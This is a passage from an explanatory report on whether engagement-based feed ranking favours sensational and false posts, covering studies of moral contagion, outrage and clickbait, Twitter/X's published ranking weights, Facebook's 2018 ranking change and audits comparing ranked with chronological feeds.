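|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | +19% | +9% | +19% |
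| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | +17% | +92% | −13% |
| Climate change | 413,611 | +24% | +3% | +31% |

The figures for positive words about gun control and climate change could be due to chance. The figures for same-sex marriage are the most informative, because they show that words don't have to be negative to spread. Most opinion on Twitter favoured same-sex marriage at the time, and celebratory words spread while hateful ones did not. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional words also raised reposts more among people who shared the politics of the post's author than among opponents. This fits the idea, set out in *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, that people share such posts partly to affirm which group they belong to.

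Researchers dispute whether the words themselves cause reposts. In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects including COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and Brexit. Moral-emotional words were associated with more reposts in only two of the six. In one of those two, the COVID-19 tweets, the association disappeared when the researchers added the original study's controls.

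Burton and his co-authors then tested a deliberately absurd alternative, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. In four of the six collections, tweets with more of these letters got more reposts. In five, the letter count predicted reposts better than the count of moral-emotional words did. The researchers wanted to show that large collections of tweets contain many accidental correlations, so a correlation alone is weak evidence of a cause.

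Their failures to find the effect are weaker evidence against it than they seem. Three of the six collections had fewer than 10,000 tweets, and one of those included only tweets with more than 1,000 reposts, so it had no ordinary tweets to compare with the viral ones. But the #MeToo collection had 151,035 tweets and showed no positive effect either.

Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They published their plan in advance, repeated the original analysis on 849,266 tweets, and pooled the available studies. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, which tracks replications of the 2017 study, puts the pooled estimate at 13% more reposts per word, with a plausible range of 6% to 20%. The correlation therefore holds on average, though it is smaller than the first study suggested.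 Repeating the analysis on more tweets cannot answer the objection that a correlation doesn't establish a cause.

The Upworthy tests were randomised, so they can show cause and effect, and in them moral words lowered the click rate. They measured private clicks, so they don't refute the finding on reposts, but they suggest that moral language encourages sharing more than reading. Neither kind of study sorted messages by accuracy. True and false tweets about a politician's crime can contain the same words, so there is no obvious reason for the effect to differ between them, but these studies didn't test that.

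### Outrage

McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues tested whether misinformation draws more outrage than trustworthy news in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, published in *Science* in 2024. Dolan (2025) describes the work for the psychology news site PsyPost in *Misinformation thrives on outrage, study finds*. The researchers first looked at more than a million links on Facebook and about 44,000 tweets, and classed each link as trustworthy or misinformation by its source. They measured outrage by counting "Anger" reactions on Facebook and by using a program to detect it in replies and quote tweets.

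Links to misinformation sources provoked more outrage than links to trustworthy ones. On both platforms, posts that provoked more outrage were shared more, and on Facebook this relationship was stronger for misinformation. People were also more likely to share links that provoked outrage without reading them first, especially when the links led to misinformation sources. Someone who shares an article without reading it can't notice that it doesn't support its headline.

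These are correlations, so the team also ran two experiments with 1,475 people in total. In one, participants saw 20 headlines, half from trustworthy sources and half from misinformation sources. Some headlines in each half were likely to provoke outrage and others were not. Participants rated how likely they were to share each one, from 1 to 4. They were more willing to share the headlines likely to provoke outrage, and their willingness did not differ significantly between trustworthy and misinformation sources.

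This finding is the most direct support for the premise that sensational posts draw more reactions whether they are true or false, but it has three limitations. Participants stated an intention to share but did not actually share anything. The outrageous and calm headlines were about different stories, so they differed in subject as well as in how much outrage they provoked. The test found no significant difference between trustworthy and unreliable headlines, but it may have missed a small one.

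In the second experiment, participants rated the accuracy of the same headlines. They rated trustworthy ones as more accurate overall, and outrage made no significant difference to their ratings. But *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a review of psychological studies, describes work in which angrier people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, and improved when they tried to calm down. The results may differ because a headline that could provoke outrage does not anger everyone who reads it.

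The review also reports that readers become sceptical of news full of angry language, so expressing anger is not the same as provoking it. The post "Children drank LEAD at this school for eleven days. Nobody told their parents." contains no angry words, but it would make most parents furious. A program that counts emotional words would miss that effect, which may be one reason studies of wording find smaller and less consistent effects than studies of how readers respond.

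There is also some evidence that false posts are more often sensational than true ones, which would help them spread even if people ignored accuracy. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* cites a review in which 14 of 15 studies found more emotional arguments and rhetoric in misinformation than in factual material.

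### Inattention to accuracy

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that most people can tell true from false reasonably well when they think about it, but that a feed directs their attention to other things, such as whether friends will enjoy a post. *Incorporating Psychological Science Into Policy Making* summarises this as a failure to think a claim through enough to see that it is unfounded. This explanation suggests a simple remedy, which is to remind people about accuracy before they share.

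When people forget to consider accuracy, being false does little to reduce the reactions a post gets, and a true post loses the advantage it would otherwise have. Inattention to accuracy is therefore the only one of these mechanisms that specifically benefits false posts. It doesn't explain why sensational posts are attractive, but it can operate alongside the other mechanisms.

Critics answer that people who share dubious posts often do so knowingly. Brady told PsyPost that much research assumes people want to share accurate information, but that people also share things because they match their group's beliefs. If so, a reminder about accuracy would do little, since the person never meant to vouch for the facts. He suggested that getting people to pay more attention to facts might not work on the most outrageous misinformation, though he said finding the best remedies would take more research.

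In the outrage experiments, participants could distinguish trustworthy headlines from misinformation when asked about accuracy, yet they were about equally willing to share either. They may have forgotten about accuracy when deciding what to share, or they may have remembered it and cared more about something else. Researchers can test these explanations by reminding some participants about accuracy, which should change what forgetful people share but not what the others share. Social media users include both kinds of people, so the average effect of a reminder mainly measures how common each kind is.

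### Clickbait in surveys and in logged data

Vijaykumar varied the style and accuracy of mock posts separately and found evidence to the contrary. Participants said they were unlikely to like, comment on or share the posts, and least likely for clickbait. They were also less willing to like or comment on false posts, but no less willing to share them. The sharing result resembles the one from the outrage experiment, and it is what inattention would produce.

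Clickbait style also made posts seem less truthful and credible. The effect was larger for true posts than for false ones, possibly because false posts had less credibility to lose. A newspaper that puts a clickbait headline on an accurate story could therefore lose readers' trust without gaining any extra reactions.

Logged behaviour on Twitter seems to contradict this. Khawar and Boukes found that among 25,600 tweets by four American news outlets, those with more sensational features got more likes. Survey answers can differ from what people do because of errors of memory, the way researchers frame their questions, and the wish to look good, according to *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, which adds that laboratory studies usually simplify the situation. Few people like to admit that they fall for clickbait. In Vijaykumar's experiment, the participants who knew most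 about how news media work accounted for most of the drop in engagement with clickbait. They may have been better at resisting it, or more aware of which answer would look better.

A survey also makes people look at every post. In a feed, people scroll past most posts without looking at them, and much of a sensational headline's effect comes from making them stop. Asking participants to rate each post in turn removes that advantage. Surveys also measure the typical response, while a post's success may depend on the reactions of very few people. At Upworthy, fewer than 2 in every 100 people who saw an average headline clicked on it.

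But logs don't measure only what people like. A tweet's likes also depend on how many people saw it, and outlets may save their most excited wording for stories that would do well anyway. Clickbait doesn't always do better in logged data, either. *Click me…! The influence of clickbait on user engagement in social media* (2022) found that news publishers' Facebook posts got about a quarter fewer reactions, shares and comments when their headlines used common clickbait phrases, such as "this will blow your mind".

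Treating clickbait and outrage separately resolves part of the disagreement. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That's the Point* describes research that separated "rage bait", which aims to anger readers, from "information bait", which holds back part of the story to make them curious. Posts with rage bait were nearly three times as likely to be shared as posts without clickbait, while information bait got fewer likes, shares and comments. This makes sense because people can react to an outrageous headline at once, but a headline that withholds the story gives them nothing to react to until they click. A study of likes and shares doesn't count those clicks.

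Sensational wording may also be less necessary than publishers think. In *Disse nyhetene klikker vi lettest på*, an article on the Norwegian site Forskersonen about which news people click on, Trattner (2026) reports that he and his colleagues used AI to rewrite headlines to seem less polarising to readers without reducing their interest.

### Food fears on TikTok

The premise that sensational posts draw more reactions holds up worst for fear. Shin and Chaudhary (2026), in *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers*, studied 97,234 TikTok videos about food and nutrition, including warnings that ordinary foods are "toxic" or that people should "never eat" them. They gave each video to an AI model, which followed written rules to label it as fear or non-fear. When two human annotators agreed on a label, the model matched them 96% of the time, although it applied the fear label too often. The table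 gives the value for the median video in each group.

| | Fear videos | Other food videos |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,033 | 2,741 |
| Likes per 1,000 views | 29.0 | 32.5 |
| Comments per 1,000 views | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Shares per 1,000 views | 1.42 | 0.61 |
| Days until half the comments had arrived | 1.82 | 1.03 |

Fear videos had 62% fewer views than other food videos and slightly fewer likes per view, and the difference in comments could be due to chance. But viewers shared them more. After the researchers allowed for views, length, year and the search terms that had found the videos, fear videos still had 1.7 to 2.1 times as many shares per view, and discussion of them lasted 1.6 times as long. Because of the smaller audience, a fear video would still get fewer shares in total at these median rates, about 1.5 compared with about 1.7 for another food video.

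Comments under fear videos were angrier and more disgusted than those under other videos, but hardly more fearful. Commenters blamed regulators and food companies, so people may share these videos because they use fear to provoke outrage. About 14% of replies under fear videos challenged or corrected a health claim, compared with 4% under other videos.

The differences shrink when each creator's videos are compared only with each other. Only 1,620 creators had both kinds in the sample, partly because the researchers included at most two videos per creator. Among them, fear videos had 1.22 times as many shares per view, and their discussions did not last reliably longer. Much of the overall gap may therefore come from differences between creators. The researchers had no follower counts, so they could not tell whether creators of fear videos had smaller audiences.

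The study doesn't separate style from accuracy. The researchers counted a video as a fear video only if it created unnecessary fear, and they put responsibly presented food recalls in the other group. They describe most of the fear videos as exaggerated or misleading, but rarely outright false. A true but alarming video about lead in a school's water could fall into either group, depending on how its maker presented it.

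The view counts reflect TikTok's choices as well as viewers'. The company's recommendation system determines who sees a video, and the researchers could not see when or to whom it had shown each one. It might show alarming videos to fewer people from the start, or stop showing them when the first viewers scroll past. The discussions may last long because viewers return to argue, or because TikTok keeps showing widely shared videos to new people weeks after they were posted.

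## How predicted reactions become reach

The critics' second premise is that ranking gives more reach to posts with higher predicted reactions and little or no weight to accuracy. Companies keep most of their ranking rules secret, so outsiders usually have to guess how they work, as with the fear videos on TikTok. X is the main exception. It published much of its code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and published newer versions in 2026, so anyone can follow a post through most of the system and look for any step where its accuracy might matter.

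### From 1,500 posts to one score

People posted roughly 500 million tweets a day in 2023, according to Twitter, and the company's programs chose a handful of these each time someone opened the "For You" feed. They first gathered about 1,500 candidates, on average half from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. One model estimated how likely the user was to interact with each followed account, and accounts with higher estimates had more of their posts included. Other programs selected posts by strangers based on what people with similar interests had reacted to.

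A small, fast model first filtered the candidates by ranking them roughly. The remaining posts went to a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, with about 48 million adjustable numbers. Twitter trained it continuously on users' behaviour to find posts that would get "positive engagement", such as likes, reposts and replies. For each post, the network estimated the probability that the user would react in each of ten ways.

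A formula then combined the estimates into a score, S:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Each p is the estimated probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight the company gave that reaction. A reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists a weight of 12.0 for a tweet that led the user to open a profile.

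*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the estimates, which forecast what users will do, from the weights, which reflect the company's judgement of what each action is worth. The company can change the weights without retraining the network. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in a 2023 analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Twitter kept the weights apart from the rest of the code because it adjusted them so often, and had to publish them separately. He thought they were the most important part of the release, since no major platform had published its formula before.

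### Looking for accuracy in the score

Accuracy could affect a post's reach when the programs gather candidates, when the network makes its estimates, when the formula weights them, or in the checks that follow. Twitter mentioned only interests and interactions when it described how it gathered candidates. The network's task was to predict reactions, so being false would not in itself lower a post's estimates. The network could learn to give posts that showed signs of falsehood lower estimates if readers reacted to them less, or higher estimates if readers reacted to them more.

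None of the ten estimates was about whether a post was true. The closest was the estimate of whether the user would object to a post, for example by tapping "not interested", which had a large negative weight. Narayanan welcomed this estimate because it let users teach the system what they didn't want. But it is a poor measure of accuracy, because people may tap "not interested" on an accurate post that bores them and enjoy a false one that flatters their side.

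The checks after scoring are harder to judge. Twitter withheld most of the code that detects posts that break its rules, because it feared people would use the code to evade detection. Narayanan called this a significant omission, since platforms increasingly leave borderline posts up and quietly show them to fewer people. Platforms could also apply the "quality" scores that Cunningham and colleagues describe at this stage, and some may apply their penalties for posts that fact-checkers have found false. The formula that ordered Twitter's feed had no term for accuracy, so it could favour a sensational post whether or not the post had been fact-checked. But we can't tell from the released code whether Twitter reduced the reach of some false posts by other means.

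### A calm post and a sensational one

Suppose the network makes these estimates for one user and two posts about the lead in the school's water. The probabilities are invented, but the weights are Twitter's from 2023.

| Reaction | Weight | Calm post | Sensational post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5%, adding 0.0675 | 2%, adding 0.27 |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1%, adding 0.01 | 2%, adding 0.02 |
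| Like | 0.5 | 5%, adding 0.025 | 4%, adding 0.02 |
| **Score** | | **0.1025** | **0.31** |

The sensational post scores about three times as high, even though the user is less likely to like it. Expected replies provide 87% of its score, whatever the user would say in them. The false post about three dead children would also score 0.31 if the network predicted the same reactions to it.

A post's score only determines its place in a queue, so reach doesn't rise in proportion to score. If a user looks at 35 posts and a higher score moves a post from 60th place to 20th, the user now sees it. If the post moves from 200th to 100th, nothing changes for that user. When Twitter released its code, it was multiplying the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, and Narayanan warned against reading this as a two- to fourfold increase in reach.

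### X's weights in 2026

X released code for a rebuilt system on 20 January 2026, PPC Land (2026) reported, and X's owner, Elon Musk, promised new releases every four weeks. He called the algorithm "dumb" and said it needed massive improvements. This version ranks posts with a model based on Grok, the company's AI, and the final score is still a weighted combination of predicted reactions. However, heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* said it remained unclear exactly how the system evaluated content. In August X published much more, including details of ranking and filtering, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026).

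The August release cut the weight for a reply from 13.5 to 5.0. With the other weights from 2023 unchanged, the calm post in the example would score 0.06 and the sensational one 0.14. The sensational post's score would fall from about 3 times the calm post's to about 2.3 times, because less of the score would come from replies.

That comparison leaves out most of the new formula. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unofficial walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions, up from ten. Some of the new ones cover things people do privately, such as copying a link. The table combines weights from that walk-through, Li and Gao, and Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an X user's summary of changes to the code. Its last column gives the estimate that would move a post's score by 0.1, which is more than the calm post's whole score.

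| Prediction | Weight in August 2026 | Estimate that moves the score by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% |
| Reply | 5 | 2% |
| Quote | 5 | 2% |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.5% |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | 25 seconds |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.23% |
| Reporting the post | −234 | 0.04% |

JOPR explains that the weights multiply the estimated chance that one particular viewer will do something, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. Some users were therefore wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights because otherwise their tiny probabilities would hardly affect the score.

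The negative weights could easily reverse the result of the worked example. With the reply weight at 5.0, the sensational post leads by 0.08. It would lose this lead if the user's estimated chance of tapping "not interested" were about 0.19 percentage points higher for it than for the calm post. The calm post could also catch up if the user's predicted time on it were 20 seconds longer. A sensational post therefore does best with people who enjoy it, and the formula can keep it away from people who would object, whether or not the post is true.

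As far as Narayanan could tell, the 2023 formula did not count viewing time, and he approved. People can't help staring at trashy posts that they would never like or repost, so he expected a formula that counted viewing time to spread more of them. By August 2026 X was counting seconds of viewing, and in October Musk said the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that the effect on users' feeds was uncertain. Rewarding completed reading might help long, careful articles, while rewarding viewing time alone might help photos of car crashes.

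The published weights also go out of date quickly, so any calculation from them describes the feed at only one moment. According to Mick, by about the start of December 2026 the weight for a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in several steps.

### How early reactions widen a post's reach

One user's reactions also affect what other users see. In 2023 Twitter sorted its users into about 145,000 communities, from groups of a few thousand friends to audiences of hundreds of millions for news or pop culture. The more members of a community liked a tweet, the more strongly Twitter linked the tweet to that community. A few early likes could therefore make a tweet a candidate for the feeds of people who shared an interest with those who liked it but had never heard of its author. Twitter also searched for tweets that the people a user followed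 had reacted to, and searches of this kind supplied about 15% of the tweets in the main feed.

As with chains of reposts, a modest difference in reactions can grow into a larger difference in reach. Suppose Twitter shows a post to 1,000 people, and each reaction leads to 40 more showings. If 1% of viewers react, the first round brings 400 more showings, the next brings 160, and the total comes to about 1,670. If 2% react, the total is 5,000, so doubling the reaction rate triples the reach. In practice the growth is less regular, because posts age and later viewers tend to be less interested than the first ones.

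Reactions also affect reach more slowly, through the network's training. The network learns from users' behaviour, so reactions to sensational posts this month raise its estimates for similar posts next month, including posts by other people. Narayanan argues that this is why the data matter much more than the code, and that two different programs trained on the same reactions would behave more alike than one program trained on two sets of reactions. Readers can therefore learn from X's release what the system rewards, but not which posts it ends up showing.

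X also has rules that weaken the loop. The August code multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It also reduces the scores of further posts by the same author, to 62.5% for the next one and eventually to 25%. It can lift one post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around 15th or 16th place in the feed, if fewer than 1,000 people have seen the post. These rules spread attention among more authors, but they don't distinguish calm posts from sensational ones.

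Reach on X is nevertheless extremely uneven. Li and Gao examined 18,884 original tweets with links to rated news sources, and the 10% with the most views received 98.1% of all views. The loop isn't the only cause of this concentration, because popular authors also start with more followers. The data can't separate the two effects.

### Likes and reposts in place of replies

In the worked example, the sensational post won because the network expected many replies. Li and Gao propose that unreliable posts benefit instead from quick likes and reposts. Because the formula adds the reactions together, these can give a post a high score even if hardly anyone replies. With the 2023 weights, a 100% chance of a like is worth as much as a 3.7% chance of a reply, and a 100% chance of both a like and a repost is worth as much as an 11% chance of a reply. Li and Gao call this property "engagement fungibility",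 since one kind of reaction can replace another at a fixed rate.

Their argument depends on the difference between fast and slow reactions. A like or repost takes one click, often without reading, while a reply or quote requires people to write something. To test whether unreliable posts get more of the fast kind, they used 40.3 million tweets about the 2024 US election, posted between May and November. They labelled tweets by the websites they linked to. "Low-credibility" sites came from a combined list of fake-news and misinformation sites, and "high-credibility" sites came from a list of mainstream outlets. Only 2.2% of the tweets had a link they could label.

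Since high-credibility tweets drew more reactions overall, Li and Gao compared tweets with the same total. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes for the average low-credibility tweet, and 46.4% for the average high-credibility one. Likes, which these shares leave out, hardly differed. Low-credibility tweets averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, and high-credibility ones averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts, a difference of only about half a reply and half a repost per tweet.

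Tweets with some signs of a sensational style, such as many capital letters, got more reposts relative to replies. Angry or disgusted tweets did too, but the difference was very slight. Longer tweets and those by well-known authors got more replies relative to reposts.

Because X doesn't let outsiders experiment with its formula, Li and Gao built a simulation. They trained a small network on the election tweets to predict replies, reposts, likes and quotes, then combined its estimates with the 2023 weights to score each tweet. The 2023 list had no weight for quotes, so they set it at 2.0. Each simulated tweet got exposure in proportion to its score, and reactions in proportion to its exposure. The simulated tweets averaged 8.9 replies, compared with 8.2 for the real ones, and the balance of exposure between low- and high-credibility tweets was also close to the real balance.

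The researchers first changed the weights but still added the weighted predictions together. They tried 2,083 combinations, and 74.3% of them ranked low-credibility tweets higher relative to high-credibility ones than X's own weights did. Counting only replies and quotes had almost no benefit. The most effective combination gave all the weight to quotes, which would produce a very different feed. Using the new reply weight of 5.0 for both replies and quotes barely changed the order of posts and made no significant difference to low-credibility tweets.

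They then kept the weights and changed the way the formula combined the estimates. Under their preferred rule, X would multiply each post's score by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on T, the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes:

new score = S × 1 / (1 + e^(−(T − θ)/s))

Here θ is a threshold the company chooses, and s sets how sharply the penalty takes effect. When T equals θ, the post keeps half its score. Suppose θ is 1.5, s is 0.3, and two posts each score 2.0. A post that gets 1.8 of its score from replies and quotes keeps 73% and ends with 1.46, while one that gets only 1.2 from them keeps 27% and ends with 0.54. Likes and reposts still count, but they can no longer make up for a lack of replies.

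With the threshold at 2, low-credibility tweets' share of exposure fell by about 8%, and high-credibility tweets' share rose by 6.4%. For the gain and the loss to balance, low-credibility tweets must have started with about 44% of the exposure and ended with between 40% and 41%. The direction of the effect was the same in all 46 variations that Li and Gao tried, including different networks and different ways of dividing fast reactions from slow ones. Applying the same kind of threshold to likes and reposts had a smaller effect, which suggests that the result depends on the mix of reactions.

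The effect on what people see might be smaller than the 8% suggests, because users mostly look at the top of a feed and the rule mainly reorders the middle. The top 10% of tweets were the same with and without the threshold, and so were more than 98% of the top 20%. Li and Gao count this as an advantage, because a company could adopt the rule without losing engagement.

The paper's title also overstates what the simulation can show. Low-credibility tweets got about a third as many views on average as high-credibility ones in the real data, and they also got less exposure in the simulation. Li and Gao use "narrowing the gap" to mean that low-credibility tweets, which were already behind, fell further behind. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that the additive formula gives unreliable sources more reach than a formula that required replies would.

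Their network was much simpler than X's. It used 18 facts about the tweet, its author and the time of day, while X's used several thousand and made separate estimates for each viewer. It also predicted far higher reaction rates than real viewers produce. For the low-credibility tweets in the matched comparison, its average predicted chance of a like was 48.5%, while the average tweet in the whole collection got 39 likes from 2,108 views, or about 2%. The simulation is therefore better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size.

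The labels describe websites, so the study provides little evidence about false claims. Li and Gao therefore had an AI model rate whether 400 of the tweets were misleading, without seeing which source they linked to. The threshold pushed down misleading tweets slightly less than the others. The result was the same for 851 tweets with Community Notes, which are corrections written by X's users, because these tweets relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets without notes. Adding a program that judged the text itself did push misleading tweets down. Li and Gao concluded that predicted reactions carry little information about whether a claim is true, so a formula that uses only those predictions can't tell true posts from false ones, whatever its weights.

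Their argument also assumes that replies are thoughtful. Writing one takes more effort than a click, but angry people write replies too, and McLoughlin and her colleagues measured outrage on Twitter partly through replies. Posts that don't deserve replies can also ask for them. X's code now labels posts that push people to reply and, by its own description, stops counting predicted replies to them, though Mick could not confirm that this last step was already in force. A threshold that requires replies would hold back an unreliable article that people repost without replying, but it might favour an insult that starts a long argument.

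X has written a rule closer to Li and Gao's reasoning, but had not switched it on by about the start of December. The rule would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than 7 reposts for every 100 likes, or far more clicks on its link than usual. X calls what the rule detects "negativity". The rule identifies a kind of post from the balance of reactions, which a simple weighted sum can't do. It would also penalise an urgent, accurate warning that people repost without liking.

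### Facebook's change in 2018

Facebook's change to its ranking weights is evidence from a real feed, because it applied to everyone at once. In January 2018 the company announced that it would favour posts that led to what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

Details of the formula emerged in September 2021, when Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of *The Wall Street Journal* reported on internal Facebook documents. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Twenty angry faces therefore counted for as much as 100 likes, and four substantial comments counted for as much as 120. Facebook also adjusted the points for closeness, so reactions between people who weren't friends counted for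 only 0.3 to 0.5 times as much, according to *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025).

The change was meant to encourage conversation, but the formula did not distinguish friendly conversations from quarrels. According to the *Journal*, Facebook's data scientists warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. They wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Employees proposed removing an extra boost for posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. One of them told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to tests but did not want a broad change if it materially reduced the new measure of interactions.

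Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post* in October 2021 that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news. The company reduced the weight of the angry face in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. According to internal company documents, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

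This last result is the most direct evidence that weights can affect how much misinformation people see, because Facebook changed the weight in its own system and measured what followed. It seems to conflict with Li and Gao's finding that changing weights rarely helps, but the two formulas used different information. A like on X can express joy or fury, while Facebook's angry face identified one emotion, so Facebook could stop rewarding anger without reducing the value of every other quick reaction. Outsiders can't repeat Facebook's measurement from the internal documents that journalists reported on, and the articles don't say how much less misinformation users saw.

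A spokesman for Facebook (now Meta) told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. Another spokesperson told the *Post* that the company was still working to understand which content created negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could show them less. The first reply is reasonable on political division, but it does not address the narrower finding that the company's own weights had given misinformation more reach. In the second reply, the company came close to accepting that finding.

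### A model of likes, clicks and truth

Germano and colleagues built a mathematical model of why such a change might crowd out accurate information. In the model, people want to learn an unknown quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and each starts with a rough private impression of it. A platform offers them news items, each with its own estimate. The impressions and estimates are scattered around the truth, with most near it and a few far away.

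Before clicking, people can see only which side an item is on. They are more likely to click on an item that agrees with them and on one near the top of the list. After reading, they may "highlight" the item, meaning that they like or share it, but only if its estimate is close to their own impression. People with extreme impressions are more likely to highlight. The platform orders the items by popularity, which it calculates as

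popularity = clicks + η × highlights

where η (the Greek letter eta) is the weight of a highlight compared with a click.

Suppose a moderate article gets 100 clicks and 5 highlights, and an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 20 highlights. If a highlight counts the same as a click (η = 1), the moderate article scores 105 and the extreme one 80. If a highlight counts five times as much (η = 5), the moderate article scores 125 and the extreme one 160, because the extreme article's 15 extra highlights outweigh the moderate article's 40 extra clicks. The extreme article then moves up the list, where more people click on it and some of them highlight it.

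A higher η therefore increases engagement but also makes what people read more extreme and less accurate. A platform maximising engagement will usually choose a value higher than is best for its users' knowledge. Germano and colleagues suggest a tax on each highlight, which would make a high η less profitable without requiring anyone to decide what is true. When they also let the platform personalise the list by giving more influence to like-minded users, people became more polarised, but the accuracy of what they read hardly changed.

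The model assumes that estimates scatter evenly around the truth, so extreme estimates are usually wrong. This assumption fits questions whose answer lies between two camps, but not cases like the lead in the school's water, where the alarming account is true and the reassuring one is false. The model also leaves out emotion and surprise, so it applies to extreme items rather than sensational ones.

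To test the model against real events, Germano and colleagues treated Facebook's 2018 change as an increase in η. Using representative surveys from Italy and the United States, they compared how attitudes changed after 2018 among people who got political information from the internet, and from Facebook in particular, with how they changed among everyone else. This method is called difference-in-differences. If the two groups' attitudes would otherwise have moved in parallel, any extra change in the first group is the effect of the new ranking.

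After the change, people who relied on the internet for political information became more likely than others to place themselves at the ideological extremes, and more hostile towards the other side. The effect may not have been immediate, which Germano and colleagues use to explain why experiments that altered people's feeds for three months in 2020 found no significant change in their attitudes. They also argue that an experiment on a small fraction of users can't capture what happens when the ranking changes for everybody.

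The surveys are not strong enough evidence for this argument. They measured opinions, not how much false or sensational material people saw. The comparison is also valid only if nothing else separated the two groups after 2018. Italy held a general election in March of that year, two months after Facebook's announcement, and people who followed the campaign online may have moved towards the extremes regardless of the weights. The same pattern appeared in the United States, which makes a purely Italian explanation less likely, but in both countries people who relied on Facebook for politics may have been changing for reasons unrelated to the weights.

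## What ranked feeds show compared with chronological ones

A formula that rewards replies and reposts favours sensational posts, but quality rules or users' choices of whom to follow could cancel out the effect. So testing the critics' third premise, that ranked feeds show more sensational material than unranked ones would, requires comparing the two directly.

Researchers have compared ranked and chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter (later X) and Bluesky, but none measured sensationalism directly. Some measured elements of it, such as anger and moral outrage. Others measured hostility between political camps, the kind of account that posted, or whether a source was trustworthy.

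### Audits and experiments

In an audit, researchers collect a person's ranked and chronological feeds at about the same time. The person follows the same accounts either way, so the differences come from what the ranking program adds, leaves out and moves up. An audit doesn't show how people behave after weeks with one feed or the other, so researchers study that with experiments, in which they randomly assign people to a ranked or chronological feed and later compare the groups.

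It also matters whose ranking program researchers test. A company's own program is the one people use, but it combines predicted reactions with quality rules and penalties in ways outsiders can't separate. Researchers who write their own program know exactly what it rewards, so they can test engagement-based ranking more directly, but their program may differ from the ones large platforms run.

### Anger and hostility on Twitter

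Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's feed in February 2023, the month before the company published its code. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. At the same time, they collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about the tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order.

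Participants judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was and whether its author expressed hostility towards the other side. The table gives the difference between the feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings typically vary. A positive number means that tweets in the ranked feed were rated higher.

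| What participants judged | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Author's anxiety | +0.23 |
| Author's sadness | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
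| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would put the average anger rating in the ranked feed above about 68% of the ratings in the chronological one. For political tweets, the figure would be about 77%. Statisticians usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so the increase in anger was moderate and the increase in hostility was small.

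The researchers expected readers to feel happier and less angry with the ranked feed, since companies test their feeds to find out which ones bring people back. Readers instead reported more of all four emotions. Strong feelings of any kind seem to go with the tweets the program selects, as one would expect if it favours sensational material.

Readers may misjudge an author's mood, so Milli and colleagues also asked GPT-4, an AI language model, to rate the tweets, and its ratings were similar. Bouchaud and others, whom they cite, audited Twitter and also found that the ranked feed chose more emotional tweets. Nobody in Milli and colleagues' study rated whether a tweet was accurate or came from a reliable source, so an angry tweet about lead in a school's water would raise the anger score whether or not the water contained lead.

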